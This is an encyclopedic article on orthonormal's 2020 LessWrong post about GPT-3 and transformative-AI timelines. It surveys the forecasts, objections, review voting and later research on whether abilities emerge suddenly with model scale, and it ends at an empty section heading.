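# "Developmental Stages of GPTs" (2020) and its GPT-3 timeline update

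## What the post claimed and where it appeared

"Developmental Stages of GPTs" is a 2020 essay about GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. A user named orthonormal posted it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, forecasting and artificial intelligence, after the arrival of GPT-3, the third model in the series. Orthonormal argued that GPT-3 had brought transformative AI closer, meaning AI with an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution's, and that larger GPT models might get there without another new idea. LessWrong users call this a timeline update, which is a change, in response to evidence, in a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. This account relies on what other pages quote from the post, and it does not cover the post's detailed list of stages or the review comments on it.

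### Next-word prediction, from GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. At each step, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A trained model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

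This procedure includes no specific training in translation or question answering. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, explains that sufficiently varied text contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks", so a model has to learn something about the tasks to predict the text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could stay coherent for a page or more, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on topics that were common in its training text, such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable. It performed well below specialized systems at translation, summarization and question answering, though OpenAI expected its performance on these tasks to improve with more computing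 power and data.

GPT-3 tested that expectation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and called their method a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the earlier one. The architecture was the same, except that in some layers attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, focused mainly on nearby tokens. The training text was larger and more varied, and the training run was longer, at 300 billion tokens. The model was still trained to predict the next token.

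Both teams ran several of the same tests without training their models specifically for them, so the two models' scores on those tests can be compared. The GPT-3 scores are from runs with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Penn Tree Bank, perplexity (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 76.2% |
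| CoQA, questions in a conversation (F1 score) | 55 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 4% | 14.6% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20.5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about twenty equally likely words. The F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

A different way of using the model attracted more attention. Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3 they could put between ten and a hundred solved examples into the prompt, add an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context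 or few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, better than models fine-tuned for the same closed-book test. On LAMBADA, examples raised its score to 86.4%, compared with a previous record of 68.0%. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability to take on tasks from few or no examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

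OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to isolate the effect of size. Larger models tended to benefit more from examples in the prompt. The loss followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in computing power cutting it by roughly the same proportion, and this pattern held for a hundredfold increase beyond the range of earlier measurements. Results on individual tasks were less regular. GPT-3 did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading-comprehension tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3%, against 85.6% for the best fine-tuned model and 95.6% for people.

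### A divided reception

Gwern, an independent writer on machine learning, recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper went online on 28 May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing". Gwern was one of the model's strongest admirers and not neutral, but some people certainly did scoff. The best-known example on LessWrong is "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", which nostalgebraist (2020), a regular user of GPT-2, posted within days.

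Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 was a real advance because it showed what a much bigger transformer could do, which people did not yet know. For example, it could produce a rough summary of an article when someone typed "tl;dr" at the end, though nobody had trained it to summarize. Nostalgebraist's complaint was that GPT-3 showed the same thing again with bigger numbers, and that the paper focused on standard benchmarks and contained little evidence about whether the model was learning anything from its prompts. In one of the few relevant graphs, performance rose between zero examples and one, then stayed nearly flat. The arithmetic tests used fifty solved sums per prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could show the model that the forty-ninth had not. A model that can already add does not need fifty reminders of what addition is, so the test could not separate learning a task from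 recognizing a familiar one. The experiment that seemed most telling, in which GPT-3 used a made-up word correctly after reading its definition, had only six trials.

Several readers replied that this confirmation was what made the paper important. One wrote that OpenAI had predicted that the same architecture would show more general abilities at a larger scale, and had now confirmed the prediction. Another had half expected some hidden obstacle to stop the scaling. That reader's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, but their estimated chance of some sort of transformative AI within five years rose only from about 20% to 30%.

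Nostalgebraist later stood by most of the essay, but withdrew the claim that the paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. Nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI released GPT-3 as a commercial service.

Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, drew the opposite lesson from the same results. The scaling hypothesis is the view that more computing power, data and model size are enough to produce general intelligence. Gwern had expected returns to diminish at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had passed that point without any visible slowdown. Its design was also old and simple, with known flaws, which left room for improvement beyond increasing its size. Gwern also thought the benchmarks missed most of what was new, since the scores gave no reason to expect the jokes and poems that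 the model could write. By June the disagreement had reached a wider audience through Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), a reading of a Slate Star Codex essay that drew especially on comments by Gwern and nostalgebraist.

### Three claims in one

Orthonormal was among those who thought GPT-3 mattered a great deal. Another LessWrong user restated the post's central claim in a question, *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, where GPT-N stands for a later, larger model in the series. According to the question, orthonormal explained why "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" might be needed to reach transformative AI, or more concretely, "basically, GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it". Both statements are hedged, and neither includes a probability.

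The question also quotes the definition of transformative AI, "an AI capable of making an Industrial Revolution sized impact". Because this definition is based on effect, a system that changed the economy enough could meet it without matching people at everything or being artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can. One forecaster who answered the question took the definition to mean a permanent three- to tenfold rise in the growth rate of world output, which is a far higher bar than a popular product or an impressive test score.

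There are three claims here, and each could be false independently of the others. The post's title refers to the idea that abilities arrive in stages as models grow, so that a larger model does new kinds of things as well as doing the old ones better. GPT-3 offered some support, since few-shot learning had barely been visible in GPT-2. But the loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and it was not obvious that the steps in ability were real. In the replies to nostalgebraist, a user named dxu listed tasks on which scores hardly moved across the smaller models and then jumped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores were flat from 2.6 billion to 13 billion parameters and rose at 175 billion. Nostalgebraist attributed the pattern in the same graphs to noise.

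The claim that no new idea is needed is much stronger, since abilities could keep arriving in stages for years without transforming the economy. The main evidence for it in 2020 was that OpenAI had changed so little between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and gained so much. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, describes the two models as functionally similar. Participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came merely from scaling the model and its data, and several expected the trend to hold for much larger models. The weak point is that the power law describes the loss, and nobody had a rule for predicting specific abilities from it. Gwern acknowledged this, asking how one could predict what would emerge and when. One reader who was excited by GPT-3 still gave only about a 10% chance that merely scaling up existing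 architectures would lead to AGI.

How a reader judges the claim also depends heavily on what counts as a cognitive breakthrough. A bigger cluster of chips is clearly engineering, but a new way of training the model after pretraining is harder to classify. A reader who calls it a breakthrough will judge the claim more harshly than one who calls it a refinement.

The third claim, that the wait would be short, follows from the other two only with further assumptions about money and hardware. OpenAI took about fifteen months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Three more steps at that pace would have produced GPT-6 in the spring of 2024, and a fourth would have produced GPT-7 in the summer of 2025. But for each step to resemble the last, it would have to make the model at least a hundred times larger. A follow-up comment to *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?* put a GPT-6 at six to nine orders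 of magnitude above the models of the day. The low end of that range, counted from GPT-3, is 175 quadrillion parameters. Gwern thought that trillions of parameters were within reach for perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which covers roughly the first step. So even if orthonormal was right that no idea was missing, the wait could still have been long because nobody could pay for the model. The LessWrong question dealt with this by adding a second premise, that projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 were only months away, and invited readers to put dates on the result.

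### The LessWrong 2020 Review

Like other LessWrong posts from 2020, orthonormal's was eligible for the forum's annual review. *The 2020 Review*, which announced the start of the process in late 2021, says the purpose was to find out which posts had "stood the test of time". The review was deliberately delayed to give readers a year or more to see how ideas had held up.

Members had written about 3,000 posts in 2020, and the review narrowed them down in three phases. In a preliminary vote, anyone who had registered before 2020 could give a post 1 point for "good", 4 for "quite important" or 9 for a crucial piece of intellectual progress, or vote against posts they found misleading, harmful or unimportant. Posts with at least one positive vote went on to a discussion phase, in which members reviewed them until 11 January, according to *2020 Review*. A post needed at least one review to enter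 the final vote, which closed on 25 January.

For that last round each voter had 500 points. *2020 Review Final Voting* gives the number of points used by a vote of strength *n* as (*n*² + *n*)/2. A vote of 1 uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10, and a vote of 9, the maximum, uses 45, so a voter could cast eleven votes at full strength. If a voter went over 500 points, all their votes were scaled down in proportion. The rule rewards people for deciding which few posts mattered most to them. The moderators also gave more weight to members with at least 1,000 karma, the points that users earn when others vote for their writing.

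*Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports 400 nominated posts, of which 121 received a review and went through to the final vote. In that vote, 211 users cast 2,877 votes, or about fourteen each. They were judging whether a post had made a significant intellectual contribution, not whether its forecast was right, and in January 2022 it was too early to judge a forecast about GPT-6. The voters were also unusually interested in the subject. Members with high karma ranked a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra first, while voters as a whole preferred a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19.

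## Forecasts and objections from 2020 to 2022

### Two dated forecasts

Some readers tried to put dates on orthonormal's claim. *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, posted on 9 August 2020, asked for the years by which transformative AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and for a story of how the 50% case would go.

The question's premise of projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 came from Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020, Jones defined an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but have not realized it. The argument was mainly about budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones argued that any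 of them could put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger as soon as its executives expected a profit.

Jones also considered what might limit scaling. Text did not seem scarce, since a model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens and the world's 130 million books held more words than that. Chips were a tighter limit, because several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust Nvidia's supply. Research on scaling also suggested that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, only two or three times what GPT-3 had used. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) One commenter thought the real obstacle was a lack of belief in scaling. The commenter said that Google's researchers were too focused on products, and that its sister laboratory DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by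 reproducing the brain's modules one at a time. Nine months later Jones called the post "shrill" and said that persuading people with large budgets had been much harder than expected.

The user who asked the question gave the dates 2021, 2022 and 2025, expecting fast progress because each model would help researchers design the next. Another forecaster answered 2024, 2030 and 2040, and was 90% confident that deep learning could produce transformative AI given enough computing power and data and the right architecture. That is a weaker claim than orthonormal's, because the right architecture might not be a transformer.

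| | 2021/2022/2025 forecast | 2024/2030/2040 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Google offers a model 100 times larger | Microsoft releases a trillion-parameter model |
| 2021 | Governments join the race; one country or lab secretly reaches GPT-5 size | Other companies build trillion-parameter models and larger clusters |
| 2022 | GPT-6 arrives and is transformative | Work on better architectures continues |
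| 2023 | | Call centres are fully automated; cars drive themselves everywhere |
| 2024 | | A 100-trillion-parameter model writes new mathematical proofs and papers |
| 2025–2026 | | Companies train quadrillion-parameter models; world growth starts rising towards 5–10% a year |
| 2028–2030 | | Superhuman models; world output grows 30–40% a year |

The two scenarios differ mainly in spending. In the faster one, governments spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project within about a year. In the slower one, companies hold back until the last model has shown that a bigger one is worth the investment. The slower scenario's forecaster estimated that training a 100-trillion-parameter model in 2020 would take 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips 100 days and cost a few billion dollars. That sum would be easy to justify if the model were sure to be very intelligent, but nobody could be sure of that yet. The forecaster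 still expected models of this size by the end of 2024, with a small chance that they would already be transformative.

A third participant doubted that an impressive model would change the economy quickly. Five teams finished a driverless-car race organized by the US military in 2005, but Waymo didn't begin testing on public roads without a safety driver until 2017. Unreliable technology can still be useful, as search engines and machine translation are, but the participant thought that talk of a revolution implied more than that. This objection applies to both scenarios, but more strongly to the first, in which GPT-6 transforms the economy almost as soon as it is built.

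### The size of GPT-6

The 90% figure for 2025 drew the sharpest objection. A reader pointed out that it required the forecaster to give a combined probability of less than 10% to a list of possible obstacles. The scaling hypothesis might be false, or true only after ten more orders of magnitude of computing power. Engineers might struggle to train models a thousand times larger than GPT-3. Chip factories might not keep up, and a war might destroy or divert the projects. The reader thought there was at least a 50% chance that one or more of these obstacles would arise, and gave the scaling hypothesis itself only about a 50% chance of being true.

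The forecaster replied that the 90% was conditional on the question's two assumptions, but these don't fully justify it. One was only that GPT-6 or GPT-7 *might* be enough, which cannot support 90% confidence in the result. The other covered only the first hundredfold step, so the problems with engineering, chips and war remained for the later ones. On those problems, the forecaster answered that engineers would have about five years for the remaining two steps, that better chips or more efficient training would relieve the shortage, and that a war could also give governments a reason to build transformative AI.

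The forecaster's range of six to nine orders of magnitude for GPT-6 comes from three steps after GPT-3, each multiplying the model's size by between 100 and 1,000:

- at 100 times per step, 100³ = 10⁶, so GPT-6 has 1.75 × 10¹⁷ parameters;
- at 1,000 times per step, 1,000³ = 10⁹, so GPT-6 has 1.75 × 10²⁰ parameters.

Even the smaller of these is 1,750 times the size of the model the slower forecaster expected in 2024. GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, so a model a million times larger would cost $5 trillion if computing grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Jones thought the best hardware might in principle be forty times cheaper to use, which would cut the cost to about $125 billion. Both figures are too low, because a larger model also needs more training text. The forecast therefore required enormous efficiency gains by 2022, and its scenario relied on GPT-5 to find them.

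Names like "GPT-6" and "GPT-7" did not refer to fixed model sizes. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a LessWrong thought experiment about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power, describes a GPT-7 with 10¹⁷ parameters. That is smaller than the smallest GPT-6 above, and implies that each generation is about 27 times larger than the one before. The model size meant by "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it" can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on the naming convention.

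### Nostalgebraist and the fourth step

Nostalgebraist, who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, returned to the subject with a more general argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). It is an unfinished draft, written in July 2021 and published that November with a note that its author no longer fully endorsed all of it. It begins by reconstructing the case for scaling in four steps:

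1. The loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data, with no new concepts needed except perhaps in hardware.
2. It could keep falling until it reaches the entropy of text, the part that stays unpredictable after a model has learned every pattern, however difficult.
3. A model that had learned every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced geometry perfectly, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
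4. The falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. A model might become generally intelligent in the limit but need a hundred more orders of magnitude of computing power to get there. Or most of the important abilities might depend on closing the last small part of the gap between the loss and the entropy. If that gap shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−α), where *C* is computing power, halving it requires 2^(1/α) times as much computing power, which is about a million times as much when α is 0.05.

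People who believed the fourth step usually said that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist did not think anyone had measured this properly. A language model is trained to predict how a text continues, and the most likely continuation often contains a mistake. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. Similarly, training a language model directly on a task rewards it for using whatever ability it has. A prompt tests both whether the model can do the task and whether it can work out which task the writer means. Larger models improve at both, but readers tend to attribute the whole improvement to a better ability to do the task.

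Two comparisons supported this. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller, though BERT usually had more examples to learn from. When a researcher called janus repeated OpenAI's French-to-English tests, many of the failures without examples happened because the model didn't attempt a translation. Apparently, the model could already translate, and the solved examples made it clear that it should.

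Nostalgebraist acknowledged that the BERT comparison allows two opposite readings. GPT-3 might have far more ability than prompts revealed, or the extra size might have added very little. The comparison is a good argument for doubting the evidence behind the fourth step, but it isn't evidence that the step is false. The draft's confident forecast rests more on nostalgebraist's experience running a blog-writing bot. Nostalgebraist had upgraded the bot through models of 774 million, 1.5 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion parameters, and could not name one distinct ability that it had gained. Each model made sense for longer before it failed, but then failed just as badly. In one sample of GPT-3's writing, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and is then alive again in the hospital wing, and the summary abruptly turns into a film review.

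From this, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would probably automate every routine language task one could imagine giving GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would lead to little. The models might one day be components of an AGI.

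Janus, a self-described enthusiast, agreed that the fourth step was the crux and defended it with a calculation. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds about 0.003% of the time (0.9¹⁰⁰). At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore make a useless model dependable. Nostalgebraist, who had not considered this before, replied that it matters only while a model's accuracy is passing through the range where success rates climb quickly, and that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality had improved smoothly.

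Nostalgebraist also explained in the exchange why they expected so little from GPT's abstract reasoning. People often reason by producing a stream of plausible words and then stepping back to criticize it, and they can throw the whole attempt away. GPT-3 had to build on every token it had already written, including the mistakes. Nostalgebraist suspected that a language model would work better inside a larger program that could do the criticizing. Janus did not disagree, and saw GPT as the starting point for such a system. By the end, the two agreed more about what might be missing than about how hard it would be to add. If the surrounding program was simple, orthonormal could still be right that no breakthrough was needed.

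### The interpolation argument

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, written in early 2022 by a researcher who worked on AI for medical imaging, raised a different objection. It responded to a view then common among AI safety researchers, that a scaled-up GPT-3 with a few simple additions could threaten humanity's existence.

"Developmental Stages of GPTs" (2020) argues that transformers, like earlier deep networks, interpolate between examples they have seen and have trouble finding rules that hold outside that range. For example, a network trained on points from the curve *y* = *x*² can fit the curve closely where it has data, but its predictions drift away elsewhere because it has not discovered that the rule is squaring. Science depends on discovering such rules. Galileo noticed that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on its mass, and this applies even to pendulums nobody has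 built yet. The paper expresses doubt that a GPT-N could work out such a rule from descriptions of pendulums and apply it consistently, at least without a huge amount of data.

As evidence, the author cited GPT-3's score of 35% on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing gives 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which covers 57 subjects. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% overall, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could recite the order of operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures, which fits the essay's argument.

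The physics score was already out of date. In December 2021 *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 49.4% on the same subject for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, against an estimated 95% for human experts. A few months later DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.2%, according to *LLaMA* (2023), with 70 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-3. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% over all 57 subjects. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that expert forecasters had expected an average of 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla. These scores do not refute the interpolation argument, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions without being able to discover a law of physics. But the earlier physics score no longer supports that argument. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) later placed GPT-4 above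 the 96th percentile of physics students on a different test.

As an exception, the author allowed that small transformers sometimes learn an arithmetic rule exactly, which researchers call grokking. The author expected this to be rare, because the network's design must make the rule easy to express and training must then happen to find it. In one experiment, researchers built a network that could in principle reproduce Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. After more than a million examples, the smallest version had still not learned to predict two steps ahead. Also, many functions fit any set of data, so a network that fits the data may not have found the rule that produced it.

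One commenter thought it was a bad criticism to say that networks "just interpolate". Taken literally, the claim is false, since no training set comes close to covering all possible inputs. If networks instead interpolate in some abstract space they have learned, it is unclear what that rules out. The commenter also argued that most functions that fit the training data would fail on new examples, yet trained networks reliably do well on new examples, so something in the training must favour simpler solutions. This is a serious reply, and the author still needs to say which discoveries a learned representation would rule out.

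The essay predicted that a completely different architecture would soon overtake transformers, and listed several candidates, including energy-based models and architectures designed by evolutionary search. It expected GPT-like models to bring incrementally better translation, text summaries and video-game characters within a year, along with better code completion. The author had looked for a company making a profit from GPT-3 and found none, but thought that factual errors, inconsistent answers and trouble chaining steps together all seemed solvable, and that a GPT-N might still be one component of a dangerous system. The prediction about architecture bears most directly on orthonormal's claim, because if transformative AI had to wait for a replacement for the transformer, it needed at least one more breakthrough, however soon that came.

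## Whether abilities arrive in stages

The title of orthonormal's post can mean that abilities appear in steps as models get larger, or as a single model trains. The claim about GPT-6 depends on the first meaning, because GPT-3 was a new network and not a continuation of GPT-2's training. Sudden changes within one training run would not show that a larger network ends up with abilities a smaller one lacks. Such a difference could also exist if both models had learned gradually.

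### Jumps between model sizes

The best-known jump in GPT-3's results is in addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the 6-billion-parameter version got 1% of three-digit sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version 8%, and the full model 80%. Gains on most tasks were steadier. In July 2021 nostalgebraist knew of no other case in which an ability had appeared suddenly with scale.

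*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay close to chance up to some model size, then rise well above chance. GPT-3 reached this point at 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums and at 175 billion for sums with four or five digits.

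The case closest to orthonormal's claim is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected this was because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance while still reading only from left to right, so scale overcame what had seemed to be a need for a new architecture. This evidence is not conclusive, because nostalgebraist had already complained that the GPT-3 paper used a very poor prompt for this test.

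Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower the thresholds. They also raised the objection that soon dominated the debate, that a score which gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss was already improving in models whose scores were near random. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also jumped on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

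### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's choice of metric creates most of the jumps. Janus's 100-token task, in which one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, shows how. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

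| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model must get every step right. Raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes, but on a test of a hundred such tasks it would more likely than not still fail them all. Going from 98% to 99% also halves the mistakes, and it nearly triples the success rate. Someone who tested only a 90% model and a 99.9% model would see the ability appear suddenly.

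The same reasoning links the jump to the loss, which falls smoothly as a power law. If the loss per token is *L*, the probability of a correct token is e^(−*L*), and the probability that *T* tokens are all correct is e^(−*TL*). Halving the loss therefore takes the square root of the success rate. Starting from 0.003%, successive halvings give about 0.5%, 7%, 27% and 52%. Shorter answers become reliable earlier. At 90% per token, a five-token answer is right 59% of the time. This would explain why GPT-3 needed more parameters for longer sums.

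To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on longer answers jumped with model size when they counted only exact answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, though this proves little by itself because both metrics are very common. But for LaMDA, another Google language model, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the answers.

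The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, more of its answers will be perfect than the formula predicts. Berti and colleagues object to the replacement metric because it counts how many corrections an answer needs, not how far off it is. A model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 needs only one correction to reach 9724, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

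Even where the metric explains a jump, the jump can matter a great deal. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an accountant can't use a nearly correct sum. All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for such work, and a model can become useful over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Because the error rate per token falls smoothly, a developer who knew it could estimate how much further it had to fall before the model became useful, at least on tasks with a known correct answer.

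### What later studies found

Some jumps remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answers on two multiple-choice exams, and found that it still rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and loss predicted their performance largely regardless of size. A larger model and a longer training run would therefore be two ways to reach the same ability. But the relationship does not always hold. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities.

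In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a reason for the jumps that neither side had proposed. Developers usually train one large model per size, so nobody sees how much the result depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. A graph with one run per size could therefore show either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

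The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers, so the scoring rule had not created it. They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They randomized its final attention layer and output layer, then retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions from Hendrycks and colleagues' 57-subject test. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies divided into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. But the failing copies mainly hadn't learned the multiple-choice answer format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects. Nobody has repeated the experiment with hundreds of full-sized models, because it would cost too much.

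Berti and colleagues also describe a much broader comparison, by Sun and Wang, of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. This is good evidence against a size threshold shared by all models, but weaker evidence against jumps within one family, because if families improve suddenly at different sizes, the average across them will look gradual.

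By 2026 researchers had not settled on either of the original positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still don't know which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, proposes checking whether a claimed jump still appears when researchers change the metric, the prompt or the selection of test questions, and whether they can find a mechanism behind it.

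Overall progress can be smooth even when individual abilities arrive suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Michaud and colleagues that models learn separate units of ability, each one abruptly. Under this theory, some units are useful for more of the training text than others, so models learn them at different times and the total loss falls smoothly. This is a much weaker idea of stages than a general change from one GPT to the next. It also fits the view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps. According to the report, the jump is no more than 50 percentage points on most tasks with reported emergence.

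### New abilities or more reliable ones

Nostalgebraist doubted that there were stages at all. On this view, scale mostly removes noise from abilities that small models already have, and the loss function explains why. Because the loss is −log *p*, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% reduces the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore strongly favors fixing a model's worst weaknesses first. Nostalgebraist expected each ability to appear early in a poor form and then improve slowly, unlike the stages people expect in a child's development.

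OpenAI researchers had reported an apparent counterexample. When they asked models to name the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest gave almost no probability to the right answers. Larger ones ranked George Washington highest for both questions, and only models with around 3 billion parameters got both right. Nostalgebraist instead gave the models a chronological list of presidents and looked at their ranked predictions for each new name. The smaller GPT-2 models often had the right name in their top ten, so a score based only on the top prediction would have missed this. A list is an easier test than a direct question because it provides the order and the format, but the result shows that an apparent stage can depend on how researchers test for the ability.

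Janus found the same sensitivity in GPT-3 itself. The model sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time when given a plain description of the task, 50% when given ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like Python documentation. Testing only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

Nostalgebraist's main evidence was that GPT-3 roughly tied with the much smaller BERT-Large. The draft said nobody knew how much more GPT-3 could do than its prompts revealed. In November 2021, nostalgebraist added that this was wrong, because a paper from that March had described a way to find out. The method, P-tuning, uses training examples to optimize the prompt itself, and it made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. This suggests that ordinary prompts had understated what GPT models could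 do, and that the comparison with BERT had underrated GPT-3. But nostalgebraist knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3, so the value of its extra size remained uncertain.

A second correction was that arithmetic was not the only exception to smooth improvement. Nostalgebraist had written the draft without knowing about BIG-Bench, whose organizers had shown preliminary results in May 2021. In those results, performance improved smoothly on two tasks and changed suddenly on two others at around 100 billion parameters.

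Schaeffer's results support nostalgebraist's account of what changes, which is that each token in an answer becomes a little more likely to be right. They give less support to the conclusion that nothing important is new, because greater reliability alone can make a model usable.

### Stages within one training run

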